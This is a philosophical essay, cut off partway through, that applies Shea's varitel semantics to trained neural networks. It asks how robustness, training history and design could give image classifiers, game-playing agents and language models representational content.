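# Task functions and representational content in neural networks under Shea's varitel semantics

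## Representation, function and trained networks

An artificial neural network that sorts photographs turns each picture into numbers, passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs a label such as "cat". Researchers who look inside these networks often find a state, perhaps a pattern of numbers in a middle layer, that occurs mostly when the picture shows a cat, and they describe that state as representing a cat. What makes that description true, if it is true? And what would have to go wrong for the state to represent a cat when the picture doesn't show one?

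Philosophers have long asked both questions about states of the brain. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Nicholas Shea (2018) answered them with a theory he calls varitel semantics. Roughly, to find out what an internal state is about, one looks at what the system reliably achieves, how it came to achieve that, and which links between its internal states and the world explain the achievement. Shea developed the theory on cases from psychology and neuroscience. He also counts computers and control devices among the systems whose behaviour can come from processing representations, so trained networks are a fair test of the theory.

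### Content, vehicles and mistakes

The content of a state is what it is about, or the condition under which it is correct. The vehicle is the physical or computational state that carries the content. Shea illustrates the difference with the string "barn", which means a farm building in English and a child in Swedish. The vehicle is the same in both languages, but its content depends on how the string is used.

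The obvious vehicles in a network are patterns of activation, the numbers that its units take on while it processes an input. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that a network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats, so patterns of activation may not carry everything it represents.

A classifier's output label means "cat" because people attached that word to that output. Shea treats content of this sort as derived directly from their intentions, so it needs no deep theory. But if an activation pattern in the middle layer is about cats, its content has to come from somewhere other than an interpreter, because nobody attached a word to it. Brain states raise the same difficulty, since an inner reader who understood them would need contentful states of its own, whose content would also have to be explained.

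The hard part is explaining how a representation can be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The representation is a state of the person's brain. Its target, the thing it is aimed at on this occasion, is the paper, and its content is *cat*. The person is mistaken because the target does not fit the content.

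Suppose a state represented whatever causes it. If crumpled paper caused a person to think they saw a cat, the content of their state would be *cat or crumpled paper*, and they would have made no mistake. The same reasoning would rule out every other error, which philosophers call the disjunction problem. The problem also arises when a classifier labels a fox "cat".

Correlation alone does little better. As Shea points out, any state correlates with many conditions at once, and a neural state usually correlates most strongly with the neural states that cause it or result from it, rather than with anything in the outside world. Disjunctive conditions add to the problem, because a sighting that makes an eagle likely makes *an eagle or a crow* even more likely. Something else must determine which one of these conditions the state has to match to be correct.

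For Shea the choice matters because content is used to explain behaviour, with correct representation explaining success and misrepresentation explaining failure. For example, cells in a rat's hippocampus represent where the rat is. If they misrepresent its position, the rat heads the wrong way and misses the food, even though the cells affect one another exactly as they would if the rat were where they indicate.

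### Functions from past selection

Teleosemantics, the family of theories closest to Shea's, uses functions to pick out the right condition. These are usually etiological functions, effects that explain, through past selection, why the things that produce them exist. In Papineau's version, from *Teleosemantics* (2016), a trait has function F if it is present now because selection favoured its ancestral versions for producing F. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts.

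Such functions appeal to anyone who needs an account of error, because a thing can have a function that it cannot perform or that it almost never fulfills. A damaged pineal gland that no longer secretes melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why biologists say that it malfunctions. Almost all sperm die without reaching an egg, as Papineau notes, but their function is still fertilization. What a thing does can therefore differ from what it is for, and those who use functions to explain error hope that the difference between what causes a representation and what it represents is a case of this.

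The standard example is the frog, which darts out its tongue at almost anything small and dark that moves past its eyes. Ancestral frogs with this reflex caught insects often enough for selection to favour it, so the visual state that triggers the tongue has the function of helping the frog catch food. When a passing speck of dirt triggers the state, the frog darts out its tongue but gets no food. This looks like a mistake, and the function explains why it is one, though philosophers have long disputed whether the state means *fly*, *food* or *small dark moving thing*.

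Ruth Millikan, one of the founders of the approach, determines what a representation means by looking at its consumer, the part of the system that uses it. In the frog, this is the prey-catching mechanism. She asks what conditions had to hold on past occasions when the mechanism acted on the representation and did something that selection favoured. There had to be frog food where the frog snapped, so the representation means that there is frog food there. This method can give quite specific contents. A honeybee's dance with two seconds of vertical waggling might mean that there is nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun, because that is the condition under which foraging in response to such a dance succeeded.

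Papineau's schema has the same structure. A consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B, and its biological purpose is some end E. R then represents C, the condition that ensures B brings about E. Papineau also applies this to beliefs and desires. A desire for food has the function of getting food into the body. If a belief and that desire together cause someone to go to the fridge, the belief is true if and only if going there would satisfy the desire.

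Fred Dretske starts instead with what a state indicates. In his strict sense, a state indicates a condition if, given certain background circumstances, the state never occurs without the condition. Smoke detectors and doorbells indicate things in this way as long as those circumstances hold. An indicator becomes a representation when selection or learning recruits it because of what it indicates. Suppose a light comes on whenever there is a peanut on an animal's right, and the animal gets the peanut by reaching right. The reward strengthens the habit of reaching right when the light comes on. The internal state that now drives the reach has acquired the function of indicating a peanut on the right, and it can fail to do so when circumstances change.

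Critics bring five charges against accounts that rest function on selection history alone:

1. A system with no history of selection has no content at all, even if it is an exact physical duplicate of a system that does (the "Swampman" of a well-known thought experiment).
2. Whatever an individual learns during its life has only the functions that derive from the evolved purpose of its learning mechanism, and these are often too general to settle a content.
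3. Content depends on a dedicated user of the signal, and in a brain with dense forward, backward and sideways connections there may be no such part.
4. Content stays indeterminate, because several descriptions of the condition that mattered to selection fit the history equally well.
5. Past selection seems irrelevant to present behaviour, which depends only on how the system is built and placed now.

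The charges do not apply equally to every author, and the charge about learning is the clearest case. Millikan and Papineau both allow that learning can itself be a kind of selection that confers functions directly, and Dretske's account of how content explains behaviour rests on learning from reward. Shea's narrower complaint still applies. When someone hears a loon's call a few times, a general-purpose mechanism for finding patterns in sound may learn to complete it. The mechanism's evolved purpose, which is to find useful patterns, does not settle whether the new state is supposed to track loons, this particular loon, or a pattern of sound waves. Shea adds that teleosemanticists have not given a principled statement of which kinds of learning confer functions and why those kinds do. This omission is serious for an artificial network, because it has no biological ancestors and everything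 it can do comes from design and training.

### How a network comes by its states

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Each unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a simple curve or threshold. The result is the unit's activation, which feeds the next layer. After training, the weights normally stay fixed, while the activations change with each input. A state that represents *this* picture as showing a cat must therefore be a pattern of activation, which the weights produce from the input.

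Training sets a network's weights. Engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from what they want, and use gradient descent to reduce it. For each weight, a program calculates how the loss would change if the weight increased slightly, then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

A network with a single weight *w* and a single input *x* = 1 can illustrate one training step. Its output, *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*wx*)), is the probability it gives to "cat". If *w* is −1.39, then *p* is about 0.20. The picture shows a cat, so a common loss, −ln *p*, is about 1.61. The slope of the loss with respect to *w* is (*p* − 1)*x*, or about −0.80. A step of size 0.5 against the slope raises *w* by 0.40, to −0.99. The network now gives "cat" a probability of about 0.27 for the same picture, and the loss falls to about 1.3. Real training repeats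 this for millions or billions of weights over an enormous number of examples.

In ordinary training, the loss depends only on the network's output. Training changes the internal states in whatever way improves that output, and no one specifies what a middle layer should represent. The content of those states is therefore an open question, even for the people who built the network.

Engineers usually train large language models in two stages. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents, and the loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the piece that actually comes next. In fine-tuning, engineers adjust the same weights further using examples of good answers, people's ratings, or rewards for completing a task. A single pattern of activation can thus result from both stages, even though success meant something different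 in each.

### Shea's proposal

For Shea, a task function is an outcome that a system produces robustly, in response to different inputs and across different relevant conditions, and that is also stabilized or intentionally designed. An outcome is stabilized if producing it in the past contributed systematically to evolutionary success, to learning, or to an organism's survival. The system's internal states can bear exploitable relations to the world, which are relations the system can use. Shea identifies two, correlation and structural correspondence. In structural correspondence, relations among internal states match relations among things outside, as distances on a map match distances on the ground. The relations that directly explain how the system performs its task functions determine what its states represent. Shea argues that content explains behaviour because robustness, stabilization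 and internal states with exploitable relations to the world tend to occur together in nature.

Mountain chickadees hide food and can retrieve it from various starting points, however they hid it. Finding food kept Jayla, a chickadee Shea imagines, alive in the past, which is part of why she is here to find it today. It also reinforced the habits that led to it, and selection favoured her ancestors for the same ability. Robustness and stabilization are connected in her case, because an animal seldom reaches the same outcome from many starting points by luck. Natural selection builds in backup routes and learning adds ways round obstacles, while mere survival preserves the whole set of dispositions. To achieve such outcomes in changing surroundings, an animal often needs internal states that track the things that matter. Shea grants, however, that an embryo can develop reliably through parallel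 and backup mechanisms that represent nothing.

Because the features cluster, someone who recognises a system of this type can infer a good deal more about it. Shea contrasts this with the category *physical object under 10 kg*, which covers a vast number of things and tells us almost nothing else about them. Knowing a system's representational content also helps us predict its mistakes. Suppose a system registers the colour and movement of small patches, then combines them to work out how a whole surface is moving. If it gets a patch's colour wrong, it will probably misjudge the surface's motion too. An error about the surface won't affect how it registers the patches if processing runs only forward.

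The argument rests mainly on animals, in which selection, learning and survival usually favour the same outcomes. A classifier has training and design as sources of function, but it cannot meet the survival condition, which Shea restricts to organisms. He also concedes that content explains less when the sources of function favour different outcomes, as with a rat that learns to press a lever for electrical stimulation of its own brain, to no biological benefit. The existence of the cluster in nature is therefore no evidence that a given network belongs to it, and membership has to be shown case by case.

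Calder and Lee raise a more general doubt in their review of Shea's book, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*. They were "somewhat unconvinced" that the theory by itself secures the realism Shea wants. He infers the reality of representations from the explanatory value of content, and they would have liked a defence of that kind of inference, though they blame the wider debate more than the book for its absence. For a neural network, the doubt is about whether the candidate vehicles carry content, since anyone with access to the model can read off its activations and confirm that the vehicles exist.

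### What the theory covers

Shea limits the theory to what he calls subpersonal states. These are representations whose content does not depend on consciousness, on justifying a person's beliefs, on serving as reasons that people give one another, or on having a structure like that of natural-language sentences. Beliefs and desires fall outside the theory, and he expects them to need a different one. The restriction is useful for language models because a researcher could establish, on Shea's terms, that a pattern of activation represents some condition without showing that the model believes anything. However, varitel semantics would not apply to a state in a language model if its content did depend on sentence-like structure or on exchanging reasons with users.

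Shea is also a pluralist. The "vari" in "varitel" refers to variation in the relations that a system exploits and in the functions they serve, and the "tel" comes from "teleofunction". He recognises two exploitable relations, correlation and structural correspondence, and four sources of function: natural selection, learning from feedback, the persistence of an organism, and deliberate design. Each pairing of a relation with a source of function gives a condition for content, making eight in total. Design differs somewhat from the other three sources because it depends on the designer's intentions, so it cannot help explain where content originally comes from.

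Each of the eight conditions is sufficient for content, and Shea does not claim that any of them is necessary. A network state that meets at least one of them therefore has content under the theory. A state that meets none has no content of the kind the theory describes, but it could still have some other kind, and a sceptic cannot claim to have ruled that out.

### From conditions to a procedure

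It makes sense to specify the outcome first when applying these conditions to a trained network. For the photograph classifier, the outcome might be the label "cat" in response to pictures of cats, or a later result, such as a photo library with every picture in the right album. Different outcomes can require different explanations, and so can lead to different contents for the same pattern of activation.

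The next step is to test whether the network produces that outcome robustly, for inputs that differ in ways it can detect and in conditions that could have made it fail. The step after that is to examine the network's history to see whether training stabilized this outcome or only something that happened to accompany it in the training pictures, such as a sofa in the background.

On Shea's account, a researcher first identifies the network's task function and only then looks inside for the correlations or structural correspondences that explain how the network performs the task. If a state correlates strongly with cats but plays no part in producing the network's label, the correlation gives it no content.

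The last check is whether the content explains anything. Shea borrows a cautionary example from the philosopher William Ramsey. A rifle's firing pin moves when someone pulls the trigger, as it was designed to. One could say that the moving pin represents that someone has pulled the trigger, but this would add nothing to the causal explanation that runs from finger to trigger to pin to bullet. Likewise, if saying "this state represents a cat" adds nothing to a causal explanation of the classifier, the causal explanation is enough.

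## Testing whether an outcome is produced robustly

A task function needs robustness in addition to stabilization or design. Shea introduces robustness with the example of a squirrel raiding a bird feeder. The squirrel may wobble in the wind, recover its balance and get past the collar that guards the pole, and if it falls off, it can try again from the ground. Shea's definition can't assume that the squirrel represents a goal, even though it appears to have one, because the theory has to explain representation.

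On his definition, an output F is a robust outcome function of a system S if and only if:

(i) a range of different inputs leads S to produce F; and

(ii) S succeeds in producing F across a range of relevant external conditions.

"Output" covers movements, actions and their consequences. When a pool player pots a ball and wins £50, the arm movement, the potted ball and the £50 are all outputs of the player.

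Shea's main example is reaching. In one experiment he describes, people reach for a target that moves during a rapid eye movement, so they don't notice the shift, but their hand still changes course and reaches the target. People can also reach targets in many positions from many starting points. The motor system receives different inputs in these cases, which satisfies condition (i). The unnoticed shift falls under condition (ii), because the hand would have missed if it had kept to its original path.

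A slower mechanism keeps these corrections accurate. When people put on prism goggles that shift everything they see by 15 degrees, they at first miss a target by nearly that much. Over repeated trials they learn to reach it again, and when they take the goggles off, they miss in the opposite direction until they readjust. Patients with damage to the cerebellum can still correct a reach while the hand is moving, but they don't adapt to the goggles.

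A trained network with fixed weights is in a similar position to these patients. It can respond to a change that shows up in its input, but it can't retune itself when the same error keeps happening. This limits the conditions in which the network can succeed, but it doesn't disqualify the network, because the definition doesn't require learning.

### What counts as different

Shea counts inputs as different only if the system can detect the difference, and he excludes some detectable differences too. A mechanism that goes into a certain state when it detects a temperature of 20°C will probably do the same at 19.5°C, and evolution may have favoured that tolerance. Shea treats the two temperatures as one type of input because the mechanism deals with them in the same way. If a rise in light level also triggers the state, the mechanism has two different inputs. A plant that closes its flowers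 at night in response to temperature alone therefore fails condition (i), while one that responds to both temperature and light only just passes.

External conditions are relevant if they affect whether the system can produce the outcome or is likely to succeed. Wind is relevant to the squirrel, but the alignment of the planets isn't.

A ball that shakes itself constantly will reach the bottom of a rough, shallow crater from many starting points. Shea doesn't count this outcome as robustly produced, because the ball shakes the same way whatever its circumstances and so isn't responding to any input. A plant that scatters its seeds in all directions can qualify, even though it also uses one fixed method to get a seed into a gap in the forest. Natural selection will typically make the timing depend on several cues about the season, and the method works wherever the nearest gap is.

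Some philosophers would exclude the plant because they think a goal-directed system must do different things in different circumstances. Shea disagrees because natural selection often produces a single method that covers every case, and his reasons for expecting robustness and stabilization to occur together apply to these methods too. On his view, then, a classifier is not excluded merely because it has only one way of giving the label "cat".

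### An image classifier

To apply the test to a classifier, one first has to decide what the system includes. It could be the network alone, which turns pixel values into a label, or a larger machine that also has a camera and a sorting arm.

The first case is the bare network, with the label "cat" as the outcome. A network that gave every picture this label would produce it across an enormous range of inputs, but it would be no better than the shaking ball. The outcome to test is therefore the label "cat" when the picture shows a cat.

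A thousand different cat pictures could count as a thousand different inputs or as one. They could count as one because the network always receives an array of pixel values and performs the same arithmetic on it, so a new cat picture might be like 19.5°C to a mechanism that responds to 20°C. But those temperatures are neighbours on a single scale, whereas two cat pictures can differ at almost every pixel. Shea also doesn't require different inputs to come through different senses. When a monkey picks the larger of two collections of objects, Shea counts different visual patterns among the different inputs that lead to the same choice.

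The answer depends on how the network processes the pictures. If a patch of fur-like texture triggers the label every time, all the pictures are inputs of one type, however varied they look to a person. But if the network can also recognise a cat from its outline when no fur is visible, it has two routes to the label, like the plant that responds to temperature and light.

An experimenter can test whether a network produces an outcome robustly by removing one cue at a time. To use invented figures, suppose two networks each label 95 out of 100 cat pictures correctly. The first still gets 90 right without the fur texture, and 88 right when the texture remains but the outline is hidden, so either cue is usually enough. The second gets only 12 right without the texture but 94 right without the outline, so it depends on the texture. Accuracy on ordinary photographs wouldn't reveal this difference.

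Researchers can use existing test sets of altered pictures. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes several, including 50,000 black-and-white sketches; about 30,000 paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of objects; and a set with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and weather effects, at five levels of severity. The sketches are especially useful because they lack colour and most of the texture.

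Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) went further in *LAION-C*, designing distortions that are unlikely to appear even in a vast training set of web images. They cut photographs into bent vertical lines, rebuilt them as mosaics of other pictures, covered them with stickers or geometric shapes, added digital glitches, or changed the brightness in a checkerboard pattern. Each distortion came in five strengths, with the strongest set so that either people or a reference model could do no better than guess. The pictures had to be sorted into 16 categories, so guesses would be right about 6% of the time.

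The team tested 58 vision models and compared them with 19 people, who completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory. Accuracy varied widely between models. On average it was much lower than on an older set of blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted pictures, where it stayed close to or above 60%. However, the best models matched or outperformed the best people. The glitches and vertical lines effectively destroy texture, so this performance would be surprising if those models relied on texture alone. The comparison pools all 16 categories, so it is only indirect evidence about cats.

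Li and colleagues discount good results on the older test images because the web images used to train models already contain blur and noise. That makes sense if the aim is to measure how well a model handles something new, but Shea's definition doesn't require novelty. A classifier that learned from foggy photographs can still be robust to fog. The older results therefore count as evidence of robustness, and results on the new distortions show how far it extends.

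### From a label to a box

Condition (ii) is harder to apply to the network alone. Once the network has received the pixel values, almost nothing external can interfere with the arithmetic that produces the label, except a hardware fault. Fog between the cat and the camera only changes the network's input, but if the system includes the camera, fog is an external condition that could make it fail.

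Shea avoids some of this difficulty by supposing that a small network that categorizes objects has learned to sort them into boxes, so that the outcome is an object in the right box. Many external conditions are then relevant, since the object might slip or someone might move the box while the machine's arm is swinging towards it. If the arm tracks the box and corrects its path, the machine satisfies condition (ii) in much the same way as a person reaching for a target. An arm that always makes the same swing would miss if the box moved even a little.

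Changing the outcome does less to satisfy condition (i). A network that recognises cats only by their fur still depends on fur when an arm acts on its label. The network and arm together would gain a different input only if they had another way to identify the object, such as weighing it.

The larger machine also makes it harder to say what the network itself achieves. If a separate controller guides the arm, the whole machine gets objects into boxes robustly, while the network contributes only the category. Researchers can't choose the system's boundary just to get the most impressive result. Shea says that a part of an organism has its own task functions only if a stabilizing process operates on that part as such, not merely on the whole organism. The same rule would matter for a network that engineers trained on labels and later attached to an arm, because the training never operated on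 the combined machine.

### A game-playing agent

In the video game *Pong*, a network's output moves a paddle, the paddle returns the ball, and a return may win a point. Shea observes that robustness can vary along such a causal chain. He suggests that someone who could see only a video-game player's thumbs would find no apparent pattern in their movements, because the pattern is in what happens on the screen. Returning the ball is a better candidate for a robustly produced outcome than any particular command, since the network can do it with many different sequences of commands. Training may still have rewarded a different outcome.

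Varied play against the usual opponent tests condition (i), because the ball arrives at different heights and angles. Testing condition (ii) properly requires changing the game. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) did this for 17 Atari games in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. They created about 30 variations by altering the game's memory as it ran. Most, such as a road-crossing game in which the cars have stopped, were meant to be no harder for a person. The agents had learned each original game by trial and error over 200 million frames and were not trained on the variations.

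Every type of agent scored significantly worse on the variations overall. The smallest drop was 20%, for agents that work with objects in the game instead of raw pixels. The IMPALA agent still scored higher on average than the human experts used for comparison. The researchers also recruited 128 people, who each practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes and then played the original and a variation for 15 minutes each. The researchers report that people adapted far better than the agents did.

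In *Pong*, the computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's position is a good guide to the ball's height. Earlier work had found that agents use this guide. Blüml and colleagues therefore include a version in which the opponent stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. Agents play worse when the opponent is hidden or stays still in this way, even though the ball is just as easy to see and no harder to return.

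They regard this as evidence that the agents choose the right actions for the wrong reasons. An agent that relies on a shortcut can still pass Shea's test if the shortcut works in a wide enough range of conditions. A frog, for example, catches flies by responding to an imperfect sign of them. These agents produce good results robustly within the game they learned, but less robustly outside it. A total score also combines many outcomes, so we can't tell from a 20% drop how much less often an agent achieves any one of them.

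### A language model

The choice of boundary makes even more difference for a language model. The network by itself takes in some text and produces a probability for each possible next piece. A program then picks a piece, adds it to the text and runs the network again. In many products, the resulting text can also trigger web searches, run code or edit files, and a person may act on the results.

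Suppose someone asks a network for the capital of Peru. The outcome could be a high probability for "Lima", a sentence that names Lima, a user who now knows the answer, or a traveller with the right plane ticket. More external conditions can prevent the later outcomes in this chain, and the network may be less responsible for them.

The different ways of asking raise the same problem as the cat pictures. Leaving out a comma probably doesn't make a question a different input, just as in the 19.5°C example. Asking in Spanish, or asking where Peru's president lives, is more likely to count as a different input, but we can't tell from the wording alone. As with fur and outlines, we would have to find out whether the network relies on the same cue each time.

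Condition (ii) barely applies to a single run of the network, which outputs its probabilities and stops. It applies more naturally to a system that writes a program, runs it and gets an error message, which is added to the text for the next run so that the system can change the program and try again. Shea allows a disturbance to be treated as a new starting point from which the system may still reach the same outcome, which is almost literally what happens here. A network without this loop could count as robust because of the inputs it handles, but the system with the loop resembles the reaching hand much more closely.

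### Degrees of robustness

Shea doesn't set a minimum number of inputs or conditions for robustness. He says that robustness comes in degrees, and that a more robust task function is likely to give content more explanatory value. Content can group together causes that would otherwise need separate explanations, but there is nothing to group if one cue always leads to one movement. If many patterns of light and sound lead an animal to the same food through many different movements, saying that an internal state represents the food's location captures something those patterns and movements have in common.

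His example at the low end is a thermostat that has two sensors, one for sunlight and one for thermal expansion, and controls both a radiator and an air vent. It meets his conditions for content, but describing what its states represent adds little or nothing to the ordinary causal explanation. His example at the other end is a sophisticated guided missile, whose behaviour would be practically impossible to explain without mentioning what it represents.

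A classifier that recognises cats only by their fur is less robust than even the thermostat, because it has just one type of input. One that can also recognise them from outlines, sketches and cartoons ranks some way higher, since a purely causal explanation would have to describe separately how each type of input leads to the label.

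## Testing whether training has stabilized the outcome

Shea requires stabilization or design in addition to robustness, because a network may robustly produce an outcome as a side effect of something else that training favoured.

He defines stabilization first. An output F is a stabilized function of a system S if and only if producing F has systematically made at least one of these contributions:

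(i) it contributed directly to the evolutionary success of systems that produce F;

(ii) it contributed, through learning, to S's disposition to produce F; or

(iii) S is an organism, and it contributed directly to S's persistence.

F is then a task function of S if and only if:

(a) F is a robust outcome function of S; and

(b) either F is a stabilized function of S, or someone intentionally designed S to produce F.

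The same output has to meet both (a) and (b). "Systematically" excludes lucky accidents, such as a stumble that happens to knock food within reach. "Directly" selects among the outcomes in a causal chain. When a macaque reaches for a grape, moving its arm and getting the grape both help to reinforce the behaviour and keep the animal alive, but only getting the grape does so directly. The clause about learning omits "directly", although Shea's discussion of the macaque seems to apply it to learned behaviour too, which makes a difference for some networks.

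### Why Shea lists the processes

The philosopher Larry Wright proposed a simpler rule in 1973, under which F is a function of S if F is a consequence of S's being there and S is there because it does F. This covers both natural selection and learning. It also covers a leaky gas hose that keeps leaking because the gas poisons everyone who comes near enough to fix it, and a small rock that stays in place on a river bed by holding a larger rock in place above it. It would also cover a software bug that survives because it crashes the program that would report it.

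Shea thinks any single formula like this will admit too many processes. He wants only those in the natural cluster that accounts for content's explanatory value, so he lists them in separate clauses. To qualify, training has to fall under one of these clauses, and a general resemblance to natural selection or learning isn't enough.

Training is unlikely to stabilize an outcome through natural selection. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes training as a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing the loss. But the paper also notes a crucial difference, which is that training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss, whereas mutation is random. Ordinary training also changes a single network rather than a population in which some variants leave more descendants than others. Shea's first clause does extend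 to traits that people pass on culturally, but these also spread through a population.

Shea restricts the survival clause to organisms, which maintain a boundary, take in energy and continually rebuild themselves. The clause therefore doesn't cover language models, even though it looks a bit like survival when a company keeps running a model whose answers customers like and deletes one whose answers they don't. Shea contrasts organisms with a car that monitors its own state and fixes some of its problems, and a network does even less to maintain itself than that car. He does once give a survival-based function to a wheeled machine that must reach a power source to keep running, but only as a stylized illustration.

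### An objection to the survival clause

It's doubtful whether survival can confer functions even on organisms. An *E. coli* bacterium swims in a straight line until it detects a rising concentration of a harmful chemical, then tumbles and heads in a random new direction. Tumbling has kept the bacterium alive, which partly explains why it is still around to tumble. But staying alive also preserves everything else the bacterium does. Shea concedes that survival's effect is "not specific to F", whereas natural selection favours organisms that produce F over those that do something else, and learning makes F in particular more likely.

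In *Teleosemantics and Pluralism about Functions*, Hartog (2026) turns this concession into an objection. Content can explain success and failure only if there is a standard that separates them. Hartog argues that a stabilizing process provides such a standard only when it favours some outcomes over alternatives because of their consequences. Selection and learning do this, but it's hard to see how mere survival could.

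Shea could reply that survival gives an animal time to learn, and learning then makes F more robust. But in that case learning, not survival, favours F, and the reply doesn't apply to creatures that can't learn. He could also say that tumbling, unlike the bacterium's other habits, kept it alive. That identifies a cause of survival, but it doesn't show that survival favoured tumbling over anything else the bacterium might have done.

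I think the objection succeeds against counting survival alone as stabilization, but it makes little difference to Shea's account in ordinary cases, because natural selection usually favoured the same behaviour. It doesn't affect his account of networks at all. Hartog's requirement is also a useful test for training.

### Why the test looks back

Shea could instead have defined functions by looking ahead, to the outcomes that are likely to help a system survive, reproduce or learn. The philosopher Paul Griffiths defends a view of this kind, on which functions depend on contributions to future reproduction. Shea objects that almost any outcome would be beneficial in some circumstances. The cartoon character Mr Magoo, for example, survives his blunders through lucky accidents. To keep the list of functions short, we would have to say which circumstances count. The obvious candidates are those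 in which the behaviour evolved or the animal learned it, so functions would again depend on history.

The problem is worse for networks because engineers can fine-tune a network to do almost anything, so future training might reinforce almost any output.

Shea also wants functions to help explain why a system behaves as it does. Past benefits can cause today's behaviour, but future benefits of the same kind can't.

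The history that gives a behavior its function can be very short. If a child learns to clap because clapping makes a parent smile, the clapping has the function of making the parent smile, regardless of the child's evolutionary history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) presents this as an advantage of Shea's theory for language models, which are highly organized but didn't evolve. It is an advantage only if training counts as the right kind of learning.

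### What design can and can't provide

The design clause does not require this kind of history. Shea imagines a robot that finds its way to a power source from many starting points and then uses the energy to blow itself up. Feedback would never stabilize that outcome, but it is still a task function because someone designed the robot to produce it robustly.

Most commercial networks would pass this test easily. If engineers wanted a classifier to label cats as cats and it does so robustly, it has that task function. But the function depends on the engineers' intentions, so any content the middle layers get from it is derived, like the meaning of the output label, even if nobody ever thought about those layers.

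Shea's account of human learning suggests that training could give a network content that doesn't derive from its engineers' intentions, even though they choose the loss. In an experiment he describes, people learn to press the "F" key when they see one image and the "J" key when they see another, because they earn points that they can exchange for money. The experimenter chose which key would earn points, but learning still gives the key presses their function. Shea says we can explain such a habit by its past results without explaining why those results were reinforcing. By the same reasoning, we can use the loss to explain what a network learned without explaining why the engineers chose that loss.

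### Is gradient descent learning with feedback?

In Shea's clear cases of learning, a system does something, and the consequences make the system more likely to do it again. The one-weight network from earlier shows how far gradient descent fits this pattern.

Let its weight *w* now be 0 and its input *x* be 1, so that its output *p* is 0.5. In supervised learning, each input comes with a target, the correct output. If the target is 1, the slope of the loss with respect to *w* is −0.5. One step of gradient descent with step size 1 raises the weight to 0.5, which raises the output to 0.62 and lowers the loss from 0.69 to 0.47.

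In reinforcement learning, the system receives a reward for its action, but nobody tells it the correct output. Suppose *p* is now the probability that the same unit takes action 1. It takes that action and earns a reward of 1. A standard rule multiplies the reward by the slope of ln *p*, which is (1 − *p*)*x*, or 0.5. With the same step size, the weight again rises to 0.5, whereas it would have stayed at 0 if the action had earned no reward.

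The two units end up with identical weights but different histories. The reinforcement unit took action 1, and the reward for doing so changed its weight. The supervised unit had never output 1, and its output of 0.5 didn't need to affect the world. The target alone determined which way its weight moved.

A lower starting weight makes the contrast sharper. If *w* is −5, *p* is about 0.007. The supervised unit's weight rises by 0.99 in the first step, but the reinforcement unit takes action 1 only about once in 150 tries. If the other action earns nothing, the reinforcement unit's weight doesn't change until it takes action 1.

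Shea's clause on learning requires that producing F contributed to the disposition to produce F. Read strictly, it excludes the supervised unit's first step. But in a note to the definition, Shea allows near misses, in which coming close to F makes a system more likely to achieve F later. An output of 0.5 might seem to be a near miss for a target of 1.

However, the unit learns because of how far its output is from the target, not because it has come close. The step size depends on 1 − *p*, so an output of 0.5 produces a step of 0.5, while an output of 0.99 produces a step of only 0.01.

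The same note allows for negative reinforcement, which fits supervised training better. Shea's example is a rat in a tank of water that learns to reach a submerged platform because it has to keep swimming until it does. The consequences of failing to produce F stabilize the disposition to produce it. In such training, outputs that differ from the target likewise lead to corrections that build up the disposition to give the right output.

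The rat's having to swim still differs from the feedback in supervised learning, because it doesn't indicate where the platform is. Supervised feedback specifies the correct output for the input the system has just received, and *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) lists this among the features that distinguish supervised learning.

But the feedback in Shea's own prism goggles example is also quite specific. People wearing the goggles can see how far they missed and in which direction, so they don't have to hit the target by luck before they can improve. If that counts as learning with feedback, a network's training can't be disqualified just because the feedback shows which way to correct an error. The hand lands somewhere in the world, whereas training only compares a network's output with a stored answer. Still, Shea accepts points, money and smiles as feedback, and his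 definition doesn't require feedback to come from a physical result.

Supervised training also seems to meet Hartog's requirement, since it favours some outputs over others because of the errors they lead to. So there is a good case for counting it as learning with feedback, but the case relies on a note that extends Shea's definition. Anyone who rejects that extension would have to appeal to design to explain the functions of most classifiers.

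Butlin also concludes that supervised learning gives rise to functions, for a more general reason. Training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones, so we can explain a network's features by their past effects. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, makes the contrast with reinforcement learning look smaller, though he isn't concerned with functions. He argues that labels matter because they provide a way to evaluate and correct a system's performance, and that many reinforcement systems do something similar internally when they learn to predict future reward.

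Butlin concludes that only reinforcement learning gives a system goals. A reinforcement learner's actions affect what it encounters next, and it can learn to take an action because of what the action makes possible later. A classifier's label has no effect on the next picture in training. Shea's theory requires functions rather than goals, so a classifier doesn't fail his test by lacking goals.

### What each kind of training stabilizes

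What training can stabilize depends on how much of what happens after an output affects the feedback. In supervised training, usually very little does. If a photo classifier learns only from labels, training stabilizes correct labelling but not getting photos into the right album, because nothing that happens to a photo after it is labelled affects the weights. Getting photos into the right album could still be a task function by design.

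Even "the correct label" can be ambiguous. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 training pictures labelled "cat" show other animals. If these are random mistakes, those animals have no systematic connection to the label, and the stabilized outcome is still applying the label "cat" to cats. But if the labellers called every fox a cat, training favoured the label "cat" for foxes as consistently as for cats. The stabilized outcome would then be applying the label "cat" to cats or foxes, although the engineers designed the network to recognise cats.

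#### Predicting text

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) uses training history to identify the conditions under which a language model succeeds, drawing on Shea's stabilizing processes. As Butlin notes, pre-training is very similar to supervised learning, except that nobody has to write the labels because the text already contains them. The model's predictions don't affect which text it sees next in training.

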